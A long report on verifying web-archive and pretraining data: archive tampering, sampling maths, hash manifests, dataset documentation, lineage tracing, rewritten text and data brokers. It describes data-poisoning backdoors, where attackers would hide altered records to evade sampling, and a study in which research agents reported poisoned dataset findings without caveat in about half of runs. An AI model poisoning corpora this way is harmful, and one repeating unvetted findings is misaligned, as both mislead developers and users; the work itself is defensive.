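Harmless differences are so common that an outsider has little hope of noticing a malicious one. Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2017) illustrated this with a mock archive whose stored copy of a NASA page put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 406.31 parts per million in August and 270.31 in October. The edit would have changed the page's hash, but the hashes of most pages that nobody has tampered with also change.

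Outsiders can deliberately change what visitors see when an archive replays a page. In *Rewriting History* (2017), Lerner, Kohno and Roesner replaced text and images on a 2011 copy of reuters.com in the Wayback Machine, as seen by visitors, without breaking into any server. The original page had used material from another domain, which no longer had an owner. The researchers bought that domain, and the archived page then loaded their material along with its own. They switched the demonstration off once it had worked. The method resembles split-view poisoning because both rely on a stored item that refers to a domain someone else can buy.

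They also found that an archive can mix material from sites that a browser would normally keep apart, and that someone can supply a new version of a file the archive failed to capture. In a doctoral dissertation, Lerner reports that 74% of archived copies of the 500 most popular sites of the past 20 years had at least one such weakness that would give some attacker complete control of what visitors saw, as did 65% of copies in a sample from the top million addresses. In most cases only the owner of a particular domain could have mounted the attack, and Lerner knew of nobody who had. The Wayback Machine soon began instructing browsers not to load live material into archived pages, which the researchers believed would block the method they had used on the Reuters page.

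TU Braunschweig (2025) tested eight web archives, including the Wayback Machine, Perma.cc and archive.today. In seven of them, Robin Kirchner and Nick Nikiforakis could at any time change what the archived copies of their own websites displayed, even though the stored copies stayed the same. Their paper, *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (2025), also covers sites that recognise an archive's crawler and hide from it or give it false content.

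Whether text loaded by scripts in archived pages reaches a language model depends on how the intermediary collects it. Common text extractors read the stored HTML without running scripts, so they miss this text. A broker who gathers old news by opening archived pages in a browser could collect sentences that the stored page never contained. A buyer should ask whether the text came from the stored WARC files or from pages replayed in a browser.

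### How many records to compare

A developer who has a reference, such as hashes from an earlier download, may hope to get by with comparing a random sample. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the records has changed and the developer compares *n* of them. The chance that one randomly chosen record is unchanged is 1 − *f*, and the chance that all *n* are unchanged is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one alteration is therefore

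1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 0.1% of the records have changed, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999^3000) of including at least one of them. This chance hardly depends on the size of the collection or the kind of change. If a small fraction *f* of the records has changed, a 95% chance requires sampling roughly 3 ÷ *f* records. The table applies this to the 2.2 billion pages of the November 2026 crawl.

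| Altered records | Share of the crawl | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 220,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 22,000 | 0.001% | 300,000 |
| 250 | 0.000011% | 26 million |

The last row uses 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough to create a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. A sample of 3,000 records would have about a 1 in 2,900 chance of including any of them. Even the sample of 26 million would include only three on average, which would prove tampering but leave the developer with about 247 altered records to find.

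Sampling whole files is easier than sampling single records, but it can be much less effective. A release of this size has roughly 100,000 WARC files of about 22,000 pages each. If an attacker spread 250 altered records over 250 files, hashing about 1,200 randomly chosen files, again some 26 million pages, would give a 95% chance of including an altered one. An attacker who expects sampling would instead put all 250 records in one file, and the developer would then have to hash 95,000 of the 100,000 files for the same chance.

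By then the developer might as well hash everything. A single modern processor core can hash one gigabyte per second, so the release's 420 terabytes of uncompressed data would take one core just under five days, and 100 cores could finish in a little over an hour. The developer has to read all of it anyway to extract the text. A manifest with one hash per file would take up tens of megabytes. One SHA-256 value per page would take about 70 gigabytes but would show which page had changed, whereas a file hash only narrows the search to about 22,000 pages.

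Sampling is enough to catch faults that affect many records, such as a conversion error or an unannounced change in an intermediary's cleaning procedure. A full hash manifest is necessary when a few hundred altered records could do harm, when an adversary could choose where to put them, or when the developer may later have to show exactly which data a model trained on. A developer worried about poisoning by someone with access to the stored files needs the full manifest, because such an attack meets the first two conditions. The manifest helps only if someone computed it before the alteration and stored it where the tamperer couldn't change it. It can't reveal poison that was already on a page when the page was captured.

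### Independent copies and the blocking of the Internet Archive

A developer who made no early manifest may still find an independent copy to check against, ideally a duplicate of the same release that another laboratory or university downloaded soon after publication. The two holders can exchange hashes without sending the files. The files should match bit for bit, so any difference needs an explanation. With three or more duplicates, a majority can show which one changed. LOCKSS, a preservation system that libraries use for journals, works this way. Each library holds its own copy, and the libraries' computers regularly poll one another and repair any copy that differs from the rest. An attacker would therefore have to alter most of the copies at about the same time.

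A separate capture of the page by another crawler can reveal that the site gave Common Crawl's crawler a special version, which duplicates can't show. But it is much harder to compare, since the two crawlers will have visited at different times and the page may have changed in between. Aturban and colleagues point out that even identical pages can have different hashes, because some tools store the compressed bytes and others unpack them first. The developer would have to extract the text from both captures and look for differences in meaning. In the study of replayed pages, about a third changed from one download to the next. At that rate, a sample of 3,000 pages would produce about 1,000 harmless mismatches, alongside three caused by tampering if 0.1% of the pages had been altered.

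When separate captures disagree, it may be impossible to tell which is right. The computer scientist Michael Nelson adapts an old saying about clocks to say that a person with two archives "is never sure". A second archive is still worth having, because someone with only one would not notice the discrepancy.

An outside record can also protect an honest archive against a false accusation. In April 2018 the US broadcaster Joy-Ann Reid claimed that someone had tampered with her old blog, the Internet Archive's copies of it, or both. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages. Aturban and colleagues note that an independent service verifying those pages would have strengthened its case. In earlier work they proposed such a service, which would publish lists of hashes of archived pages and deposit them in several archives.

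The Internet Archive is the obvious place to look for a separate capture of a wide range of web pages, but news publishers are closing their sites to it. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) reported in January that The Guardian, The New York Times, the Financial Times and many Gannett papers were blocking its crawlers or limiting its access. In April, *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's* Wayback Machine (Lozo, 2026) reported that 241 sites refused its crawler, including 23 news organisations. In May, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, Nieman Lab counted more than 340 local US news sites that limited its access, including sites from the McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing chains. The April and May figures cover different groups of sites, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth,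 but Nieman Lab found that the number was still rising.

The publishers fear that AI companies blocked from their sites will take their articles from the Internet Archive instead. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports that no publisher had confirmed to Nieman Lab that this had happened. A Guardian executive praised the Archive as a good citizen while explaining the restrictions. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* quotes Nelson, who called the Archive and Common Crawl "collateral damage" in the resistance to AI companies.

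Blocking the Internet Archive's crawler doesn't remove what the Archive already holds, so it mainly misses new articles. Some of these publishers also block Common Crawl, in which case there may be no capture to check. The difficulty arises when a site allows Common Crawl but blocks the Internet Archive, because Common Crawl may then have the only public copy of an article that the publisher later edits or deletes.

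Missing copies also make sampling less effective. If a second archive holds half the pages and the alterations fall at random, a developer needs twice as many samples, about 6,000 instead of 3,000 in the 0.1% case, because half of them will have no copy to compare with. An attacker could read sites' public robots.txt files to see which ones refuse the Internet Archive, then alter only pages from those sites. Comparisons with the Archive would not find these alterations, but a duplicate of the Common Crawl release, or a manifest made on the day it came out, would still expose them.

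## Documenting how a corpus was selected, filtered and rewritten

A hash manifest can show that a corpus hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not why one page is in the corpus and another is missing, or how much the text differs from the page it came from. The people who built the corpus have to provide that information, and archivists have long experience of recording this kind of information.

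### Appraisal and the reasons for leaving things out

Archivists call the decision about what to keep "appraisal". They developed the practice when collections grew too large to keep whole, and they record their reasons because whatever they reject may be destroyed. Suppose a historian finds no letters from tenants in the papers of a country estate. The tenants may never have written, the steward may have burned their letters, or an archivist may have judged them worthless. Each explanation supports a different conclusion about the estate, and the appraisal record can show whether an archivist rejected the letters.

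A web page may be missing from a corpus because the crawler never fetched it, a filter rejected it, or the publisher demanded its removal, and the corpus alone doesn't show which. The reason also matters for security. An employee who wanted a model to repeat a false claim about a medicine could delete the pages that refute it instead of planting false text. Every remaining document would be genuine, so a search for planted text would find nothing. A list of excluded pages, with the reason for each, would at least give an auditor something to check.

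In *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) treat pretraining datasets as informal archives. Dataset builders select cultural material, describe it and control access to it, and others reuse the datasets for purposes the builders never planned. For example, academic researchers created the book collection BookCorpus to train a model that compares sentences, and Google later used it to train its language model BERT. The researchers no longer distribute BookCorpus, but copies still circulate. The table summarises Desai and colleagues' findings on four well-known datasets.

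| Dataset | How its makers judged quality | What they documented |
|---|---|---|
| WebText (OpenAI) | Kept pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 points from readers' votes | The most frequent domains, but little else; they never released the text |
| The Pile (EleutherAI) | Ran an off-the-shelf tool on the Common Crawl part and left the other parts unfiltered | Some detail on each part, with reasons for some exclusions |
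| ROOTS (the BigScience workshop) | Wrote rules against repetition, search-engine spam and page code | Many of their decisions, plus a tool for searching the corpus |
| Dolma (Allen Institute for AI) | Used rules, some of them from earlier corpora | Many of their decisions, plus code for repeating the work |

Desai and colleagues conclude that most pretraining datasets carry little or no information about the context and origin of their documents, and that their makers seldom explain how or why they chose what to include. The four datasets illustrate this conclusion but can't establish it, since two are fairly well documented and the paper gives no count for other datasets. FineWeb, which is newer than all four, keeps each page's address, date and file path, but even its users can't look up why a particular page is absent.

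When a corpus's developers publish an exclusion rule, others can test it. Google removed from C4 every page containing any word on a public list of "bad words". Dodge and colleagues later found that this had disproportionately removed text that mentions sexual minorities and text in African American English, while leaving in much of the harmful language. Outsiders could not have traced these gaps to the list if Google had kept it secret.

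In *Lessons from Archives* (2020), Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru argued that data collection should become a speciality within machine learning, with its own institutions and procedures. They drew on archival practice regarding consent, power, inclusivity, transparency, and ethics and privacy, and contrasted the care archivists take with machine learning's habit of gathering whatever is available. Desai and colleagues repeated the complaint in 2024, although they credited ROOTS with partly adopting the idea of letting communities contribute data.

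Some later corpus makers explain their exclusions well. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus of openly licensed text and names three sources, including a collection of YouTube transcripts, that were rejected because of "license laundering", in which someone redistributes a work under a licence they had no right to grant. For the web portion, the team searched 52 Common Crawl releases for pages with a Creative Commons marker, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand, because a marker may apply only to one picture on a page. The paper also points out that a rival corpus doesn't keep full licence information for each document, so its users can't repeat such a check.

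*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open Marin project combined 152 public datasets containing 18.71 billion documents. The project removed 2.33 billion duplicate documents, or about 12%, and another 13.66 billion tokens by removing documents that contained passages from test questions. The post links to the source list and processing code at one fixed version, so later edits won't confuse readers. But most of the text came from a handful of other laboratories, and Marin's list can't supply details that those laboratories never recorded.

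### Which documents would reveal a changed filter

Hugging Face publishes FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, in two sizes. A classifier scores each page from 0 to 5 for educational value. Keeping pages that score 3 or more gives 1.3 trillion tokens, and keeping those that score 2 or more gives 5.4 trillion, so lowering the threshold by one point roughly quadruples the corpus. If a less careful publisher made that change and reissued a corpus under the same name, whether users could find out would depend on the kind of documentation.

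Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018. A datasheet is a questionnaire that a dataset's makers fill in, with sections on motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Under preprocessing, they describe how they cleaned the data and state whether they saved the raw version and published their software. Under maintenance, they explain who will update the dataset, how users will hear about updates and whether old versions will remain available. The makers could record a filtering threshold under preprocessing, but the answers are free text, so someone has to remember to revise the figure when the threshold changes, and a program can't reliably compare two datasheets to find the difference.

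The industry consortium MLCommons released Croissant in 2024 as a format for programs to read. A Croissant file has fields for the dataset's name, creator, licence, version and publication date, and for each data file's address, format, size and SHA-256 hash. It also describes how the records are laid out. Lowering a filter's threshold would produce new files with new hashes, so a program could detect that something had changed, provided that the maker filled in the hashes, but it could not determine the cause from them. An extension to Croissant has fields for describing collection and preprocessing, but these hold prose, as a datasheet does.

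The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published its Data Provenance Standards in 2024 for businesses that exchange data. The standards group their fields under three headings. The "source" fields identify the dataset and its issuer. The "provenance" fields include the datasets it came from, where and how the data originated, and the dates of this version and the previous one. The "use" fields cover matters such as consent, confidentiality, licence and intended purpose. A buyer would see a new issue date after the filter threshold changed, but the standards have no field for filter settings.

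The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audits datasets made by others. Its 2023 audit covered more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly for tuning models, and found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of them and often gave the wrong one for the others. A 2024 audit of about 14,000 web domains found that sites were rapidly restricting AI crawlers. Kandpal and colleagues used the initiative's licence data to choose some of their sources. These audits examine who supplied the data and on what terms, so they would not detect a changed threshold.

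| Documentation | What a user learns when the threshold drops from 3 to 2 |
|---|---|
| Datasheet | The new figure, if the maker includes it and revises the text |
| Croissant file | That the files changed, if the maker supplies hashes |
| Data & Trust Alliance fields | That there is a newer version |
| Data Provenance Initiative audit | Nothing |
| Code and settings at a fixed version | The exact change, if the maker really used that code |
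| A score stored with each document | The lowest score in the corpus, and so roughly where the threshold lies |

The safeguard in the last row takes the least work of the six. FineWeb-Edu includes each page's score, so anyone who finds a page scored 2 in a corpus with a stated minimum of 3 knows that something is wrong. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC Data Curation* describes, script by script, another pipeline that sorts pages into 20 quality grades. If a corpus's maker stores each page's grade, users can also apply their own threshold.

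Recording the excluded pages would also take little storage. The Dolma 3 pipeline began with 252.6 billion documents and used 3.15 billion. A list of the excluded documents, with 16 bytes to identify each one and one byte for the reason it was excluded, would take up about 4.2 terabytes, or 1% of the uncompressed size of Common Crawl's November 2026 release. The list would not need to include the text itself as long as Common Crawl keeps the captures.

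Filters that consist of written instructions are harder to document. Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, replaces the usual extractor and filters with a language model that reads a page's raw HTML and a plain-English specification of useful training data, then either turns the page into training text or discards it. From the same Common Crawl pages, this yielded 13.5 times as many tokens as the DCLM pipeline, and models trained on them predicted text better. Anyone can read the specification, but two models may apply it differently. Running a large model over the whole web would cost too much, so Liang trained a series of small models to imitate it and used them to build a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens. The small models agreed with the large one on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page. An auditor would therefore need both the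 specification and the small models, which Liang has released.

### Tracing one training record to its source

A developer can't use documentation of a whole corpus to find which records came from a particular page. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents a tool for tracing these records, intended mainly for when a contributor asks a developer to remove their work. The developer adds one line of code where the pipeline writes each finished record to disk. The tool then computes the record's SHA-256 hash and saves it in an index with references to the record's sources. A second table holds each source's path, licence, year and authors, and a third holds the authors' identities.

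A developer can follow these references from a suspicious record back to its sources and authors, or from one author to every record that includes their work. The tool preserves authorship information that the source already had, such as a Wikipedia page's list of contributors, and that pipelines usually throw away. It doesn't infer authorship that is missing from the source.

Just before training, software converts the records to tokens and packs them into long files that don't include authors' names. OriginBlame can keep a separate index that lists, in order, how many tokens each document produced. If the first three documents have 400, 250 and 900 tokens, the third occupies positions 651 to 1,550. The developer can use this index to find a document in the packed file without labelling every token.

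Xue tested the tool on 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia with 482,543 contributors. In a subset of 10,000 records, one contributor had worked on 99. Deleting the whole subset to remove that person's work would have discarded 101 times as many records as necessary. For InternetArchiveBot, a program that had edited 7,953 of the records, it would have discarded only 1.3 times as many as necessary.

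This comparison overstates the tool's benefit, because it assumes the developer's only alternative is to delete everything. Each record came from a single page, so a list of pages and their contributors would have worked just as well. All the affected records also had other contributors. Honouring a request from InternetArchiveBot would delete nearly 80% of the collection, most of it presumably written by people, because the index shows only which pages the bot edited, not which words it wrote.

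In these tests, tracking slowed one widely used data framework by 1.3–4.0% and another by 2.1–19.0%. On source code from the Linux kernel, it slowed the second framework by up to 41%. The slowdown at full scale remains uncertain, because the web part of the Dolma 3 mix has more than 6,000 times as many tokens as the largest Wikipedia test, which had 712 million.

If someone edits a record after OriginBlame has indexed it, the hash no longer matches. The tool then uses embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) to find the old record with the most similar meaning, and copies that record's sources. Xue tested this by editing 10% of the records, deleting 5% and adding 5% new ones. The tool linked 96–98% of the resulting records to a source, and Xue counts these as recovered.

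In the test with 100,000 records, the tool seems to have linked about 3,000 new records to sources they did not come from. It matched 13,222 records by meaning, though only about 10,000 had been edited, and classed 1,827 as new, though there were about 5,000. The tool missed a smaller share of new records in the tests with fewer records, perhaps because a smaller collection offers fewer chances of a false match. For a removal request, a false link means deleting an unrelated record. In a poisoning investigation, it could also lead investigators to the wrong source.

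Xue acknowledges two limits that matter a great deal for web corpora. Developers can't add OriginBlame's records to an existing dataset, which rules out every corpus described so far unless its makers rebuild it. The tool also links the raw source directly to the final output, without recording the steps between. If the Saturn article passed through the DCLM team's extractor and the Allen Institute's filters, OriginBlame could link the final text to the capture but could not list all the documents that went through a faulty version of the extractor. Support for Common Crawl's archives is planned but not yet available.

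### Withdrawing material after a poisoning

In the earlier example of the hospital's lapsed domain, suppose a journalist exposes the stranger's medical advice as poison. A developer with document-level lineage can search for only the records captured from that domain after the sale, which excludes the hospital's own pages. OriginBlame's source table has a field for the year but not the day, so the developer would have to register each capture as a separate source to make that distinction.

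The developer can then mark the sources as withdrawn. In OriginBlame, this changes one field, and ordinary searches stop returning the affected records. The tool allows deletion only as a separate step after withdrawal. Both steps are reversible, which is useful in an investigation because a suspected site may turn out to be harmless. The developer should also keep a sealed copy of any data it deletes, since the poisoned data is evidence of what the model learned.

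Planted comments are harder to withdraw. If the pipeline records only the site, the developer has to withdraw every page with comments or search the text for the planted message. Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately, which would allow the extractor to store them as separate sources. The developer could then withdraw one account's comments and keep the articles.

Removing the poisoned records from the corpus doesn't remove their effect on a model already trained on them. The token index shows where those records are in the training files. If the developer also logged the order in which the model trained on the data, it could return to the last checkpoint saved before the first poisoned document. This helps if the poison came from a source used late in training. But if 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through the training run, the first will appear on average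 after 1/251 of the run, or about 0.4%, so the developer would have to repeat almost all of the training.

Machine unlearning, an option that needs less computation, tries to erase chosen material through a short round of further training. Xue tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on questions and answers generated from Wikipedia pages, then tried to make it forget the material of three contributors. Ideally, the model's perplexity would rise on that material and stay at its starting value of 5.0 on everything else. With one method, precise lineage reduced the damage to everything else. Perplexity there rose to between 6.3 and 7.0 when the method used the records OriginBlame had selected, and to about 7.5 when it used the same number of random records.

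However, the model forgot poorly. Given part of an answer it should have forgotten, it could still reconstruct the rest in 50–88% of cases, compared with 76% before unlearning. A second method caused almost no forgetting. Xue ran each test once and did not try to remove a backdoor. Graf and colleagues warn that dealing with poisoned pretraining data may require retraining a model from scratch, and these results give little reason to expect an easier fix. Lineage is still valuable because it lets the developer retrain without the poisoned data.

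### Text that a language model has rewritten

Dataset makers increasingly use language models to rewrite web pages, partly because good text is running short. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues describe a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens drawn from Common Crawl, including 1.9 trillion generated by a language model. A rewritten page, like extracted text, has a different hash from its source. Rerunning the rewriter is a weaker check than rerunning an extractor, because a language model may word the same page differently each time. Searching for distinctive phrases may also fail, since the rewriter can replace them all.

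The planted message can still survive rewriting. Graf and colleagues put several kinds of poison through a rewriting step. Nonsense strings and repeated commands lost their effect, but about two-thirds of the planted claims, such as that one company's products are better than another's, kept their meaning. Rewriting offers some protection against crude backdoors but much less against propaganda. It also removes traces that a developer might have used to find the propaganda later. After an attack is discovered, the developer has to remove both the poisoned page and its rewritten versions.

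Rewriting can also undo an earlier decision to exclude a page. For *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a model that handles text and images, the developers used a language model to rewrite pages that their quality filters had rejected, then put the rewritten pages, in various styles, back into training. A log that lists such a page only as "rejected" would be misleading. The developers also had a model write whole books from clusters of retrieved passages, so a single document may have many sources. Withdrawing one poisoned source could then mean discarding or regenerating an entire book.

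Rewriting can change both the content and the form of a page. According to *RePro*, which trains a small rewriter with rewards for staying faithful to the original, rewrites often drift from what the page said. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports that tables made up 1.3% of the lines in a sample of ordinary web text and 59% in a version rewritten as tables. That count doesn't show whether the figures in the tables were right. If a rewritten Wikipedia page on Saturn gives the wrong number of moons, a developer needs the original to tell whether the rewriter introduced the mistake.

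The model that rewrites a corpus can also poison it. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that when one model trains on another's output, the unknown sources behind the model that produced the output add a second layer of uncertainty. A rewriter with a planted preference for one car maker could spread that preference across millions of pages that did not originally express it. The developer can withdraw the rewriter's output only if they know which model rewrote each page.

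Tracing a text to its source after it has been rewritten is unreliable. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) tested methods for identifying which language model had produced a text about financial risk, and found that they became much less accurate once the text was paraphrased or its style was changed. Dataset makers therefore need to record each text's source when they rewrite it.

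### The least that a rewriting record should hold

InterPARES expects an archive to document how each copy relates to the original. The table uses the Saturn article to show roughly the smallest record that would serve the same purpose for rewritten text.

| What to record | For the Saturn article | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Address, capture time and hash of the capture | Finding every rewritten version of a withdrawn page |
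| Input | Hash of the extracted text, with the extractor's version | Checking what the rewriter received |
| Selection | Quality score, and the threshold or rule applied | Seeing whether an earlier filter had rejected the page |
| Rewriter | Hash of the model's files, or the version name and date for a commercial service | Recalling everything that a bad model wrote |
| Instructions | The exact prompt and settings, including any random seed | Repeating the rewriting |
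| Output | Hash of the rewritten text | Matching the entry to a document in the corpus |
| Status | In use or withdrawn, with the date and reason | Keeping withdrawn text out of the next version |

When a document is rewritten from an earlier rewrite, its entry should point to the earlier rewrite's entry, so that a developer can trace every step. OriginBlame's single hop would skip the intermediate steps. Most settings are the same for millions of documents, so they need to be stored only once. If each document needed another 100 bytes, the records for the 3.15 billion web documents in the Dolma 3 mix would take up 315 gigabytes, which is less than 2% of the size of the text, assuming about four bytes per token.

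Some makers already keep parts of such a record. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) describes a small training corpus that a language model rewrote from research papers, with an entry for every document that leads back to its paper. It also discloses that one group of sources silently contributed nothing. Missing documents have no entries, so makers should also count what goes into and comes out of each step to detect such failures. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (Fujii, 2026) reports the release of rewritten corpora with the prompts and pipeline code, which supply much of the information about instructions.

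Published samples can't replace documentation of the corpus. *IndustryLLM* (2026) prints detailed before-and-after examples of rewritten text for a model used in industrial purchasing, but cautions that they don't show whether the text stayed in the training set. The examples have display labels that don't match the dataset's identifiers, so readers can't use them to look up the text.

Even a complete entry is only the maker's assertion that a certain page was rewritten into a certain text. A developer can test a sample by running the stored input and prompt through the same model and comparing the results, though small numerical differences between computers may change the wording. If the rewriter was a commercial model that its provider has since retired, the developer can only compare the rewrite with the original claim by claim, provided someone kept the original.

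## Data bought from brokers and licensing platforms

Developers that pay for data can ask the seller for more records, while those that download a free corpus have to accept whatever its makers kept. Sellers have a reason to agree because they want the sale, but they also have reasons to withhold information. For instance, a customer who learns a broker's sources could buy directly from them next time.

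### What the sellers offer

| Seller | What the developer receives | Who can vouch for the text |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | An archive or a continuing feed of its own articles | The publisher |
| Licensing platform | Permission to use many publishers' pages, usually with access to them | Each publisher, if the platform passes on its name |
| Broker | A bundle of files gathered from others | The broker, and earlier holders if the broker names them |
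| Commercial scraper or search service | Pages or extracts on request | The scraper, but only for what it copied |

Data bought directly from a publisher passes through the fewest hands. News Corp's *Defendants' Answer and Counterclaims* (2026), a court filing by the owner of The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, cites the company's own multi-year deals with OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI's agreements with Condé Nast, Axel Springer and the Financial Times. A publisher knows who wrote each article and when an editor corrected it, and can include both in the files. Licensing platforms serve many publishers. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, began testing a system in July 2025 that lets site owners charge crawlers for each page.

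Longer chains of resale lose information even when everyone is honest. Suppose a regional newspaper prints the wrong dose of a medicine and corrects it a week later. The newspaper then sells its archive to an aggregator, which merges it with those of 399 other papers and sells the bundle to a broker, who sells it to a developer.

The aggregator describes the bundle as a whole, so the developer can't tell which statements apply to which newspaper. The aggregator's common file format has no field for corrections, so the faulty article looks like any other. The newspaper can tell the aggregator about the error, but the newspaper's contract doesn't oblige the broker or the developer to act on it. If the broker's contract with the aggregator is confidential, the developer doesn't know whom to ask. The developer's contract may also forbid it to name the broker. Then a reader at the newspaper who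 recognises the wrong dose in a model's answer can't trace how it got there.

Dishonest sellers can exploit the same gaps. Licence laundering, which led Kandpal and colleagues to reject three sources, is easier when the buyer never sees the original licence.

### The newspapers' case against Brave

On 2 November 2026 The New York Times sued Brave Software, a US company that makes a web browser and a search engine, in federal court in Manhattan. The publishers of the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and the New York Daily News filed a second suit the same day. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports the accusation that Brave collects copyrighted news from the internet and sells it to the top AI companies as training data. In their complaint, the publishers of the three newspapers call Brave a "fence", a receiver of stolen goods.

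The publishers allege that Brave has never disclosed its crawler's name, which leaves them unable to block it by name. Brave's index holds more than 30 billion pages, and the company sells access through its Search API, which lets customers' programs send queries and receive results. Stanciuc's *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (2026) reports that both complaints name Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as customers. The publishers have not sued any of the five in these cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026), the three newspapers say Brave's income from copying and reselling publishers' work exceeds $100 million.

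It is unclear how much of this concerns training. AI companies can also use a search service for grounding, which means looking up pages while a model answers a question. Brave claims both uses in marketing that Stanciuc quotes: "training and grounding several of the Web's biggest large language models". The three newspapers also cite a 2023 blog post in which Brave wrote that Anthropic had used the service to train Claude 2 to answer questions from retrieved documents. That sounds more like later tuning than pretraining.

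News Corp made more detailed allegations in July 2026. It claims that until at least March 2025, Brave's more expensive "Data for AI" tier returned up to five word-for-word passages per search result, each about 150 to 260 words long. Five of the longest would total 1,300 words, more than many news reports contain. News Corp contrasts this with the roughly 50 words in a traditional search snippet, and claims that in one case the service reproduced almost all of a New York Post article. Its other examples are shorter, with about 215 words from the Post, 140 from Barron's and 120 from The Wall Street Journal.

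Brave had sued first, in March 2025, asking a court to declare its practices lawful after News Corp sent it a cease-and-desist letter in February. The two sides dropped that case later in 2025, leaving Brave free to bring it again. Talks about a licence failed, and Brave refiled in May 2026. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Brave Software v. News Corp* (2025) excerpts the 2025 complaint, in which Brave argued that its snippets are a small percentage of largely factual articles and that publishers benefit from its search engine. Brave also argued that licensing articles for training is a different business from its own, which finds relevant pages when a chatbot needs them, but this is hard to reconcile with the marketing line about training.

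Brave did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about the November suits. No court had ruled on the newspapers' claims by early November. Stempel (2026) reports that News Corp wants an injunction and damages of up to $150,000 per infringement.

If News Corp describes the product correctly, a customer who saved its output as training data would have genuine sentences but incomplete records. In its answer, News Corp accepts that an AI model extracts Brave's snippets, so the customer gets the passages the model selected for one query and might miss a qualification two paragraphs further down. The tier also included model-written summaries, which raise the problems of rewritten text.

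Because Brave's crawler hides its identity, a site can't easily prepare a false page for it, which it could do for Common Crawl's crawler. But the publisher also can't use its server logs to confirm that Brave fetched a particular page on a particular day, so the buyer has to trust Brave's own account.

### Reddit, Google and SerpApi

SerpApi sells the contents of search engines' result pages, so its data is further removed from the original text than Brave's. Reddit alleges that Google copies a Reddit post and shows an excerpt in its search results, SerpApi copies the excerpt, and the AI search company Perplexity obtains it from SerpApi. If the writer later corrects the post, nothing in this chain carries the correction to Perplexity.

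Reddit sued SerpApi, Perplexity and others in October 2025 under section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. According to the complaint, Reddit published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and Perplexity's service was reproducing its contents within hours. A planted marker like this can show the route that text has taken, but not whether someone changed other text on the way.

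Techdirt, which opposes the suit, argues that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi was copying from Google, not from Reddit. On 31 July 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan largely rejected the defendants' attempt to have the case dismissed, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. The ruling lets Reddit try to prove its allegations but doesn't decide whether they are true. The case was still going in November, when Perplexity gave up trying to use a law firm that had previously represented Reddit.

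Google brought its own suit against SerpApi under the same section in December 2025, and a California judge dismissed the case in July 2026. Google had accused SerpApi of getting around SearchGuard, which sends a small program to each unfamiliar visitor. An ordinary browser runs the program and returns the expected answer, but most automated scrapers fail to do so.

The judge found two faults in the complaint. First, many search results contain no copyrighted material, and section 1201 doesn't cover access controls on those results. Second, for results that do contain copyrighted material, Google had not plausibly alleged that it ran SearchGuard with the copyright owners' authority. The judge allowed Google to amend the complaint, and it did so in August (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*). Google added terms from its content licences, presumably to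 show that it has the owners' authority.

Neither ruling concerns whether SerpApi's copies are accurate. Lawfulness and authenticity are separate questions for a developer, because a scraper can copy a page perfectly without permission, and a licensed supplier can deliver altered text. But lawsuits can reveal where data came from, since a plaintiff can ask the court to order a supplier to hand over records that its contracts keep confidential.

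### Poisoned datasets on sharing platforms

Platforms such as Hugging Face and Kaggle mostly give datasets away, but they share a weakness with brokers in that whoever supplies the data usually also writes its description. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether AI agents that do scientific research would notice when both the data and the description were false.

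The team chose five topics, ranging from fertility rates in Europe to the safety of self-driving cars. For each one, they altered a genuine dataset and added a misleading README, the text file that introduces a dataset. For example, a dataset on hiring discrimination ended in 2021, and the team added results from invented later studies. In one version, the gap in callback rates between majority and minority applicants was growing, and in the other it was shrinking.

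They uploaded the altered datasets to GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework. To avoid misleading real researchers, they kept the files private and changed the platforms' responses so that the agents saw them as public. They then gave research questions to three agents: Codex (running GPT-5.5), Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7). The questions never mentioned a dataset. They used three prompts and ran each combination of agent, topic, version and prompt five times, for 450 runs in total.

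| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent downloaded the poisoned dataset | 84.2% |
| It reported poisoned findings without any caveat | 49.6% |
| It reported them with a caveat or some suspicion | 9.8% |
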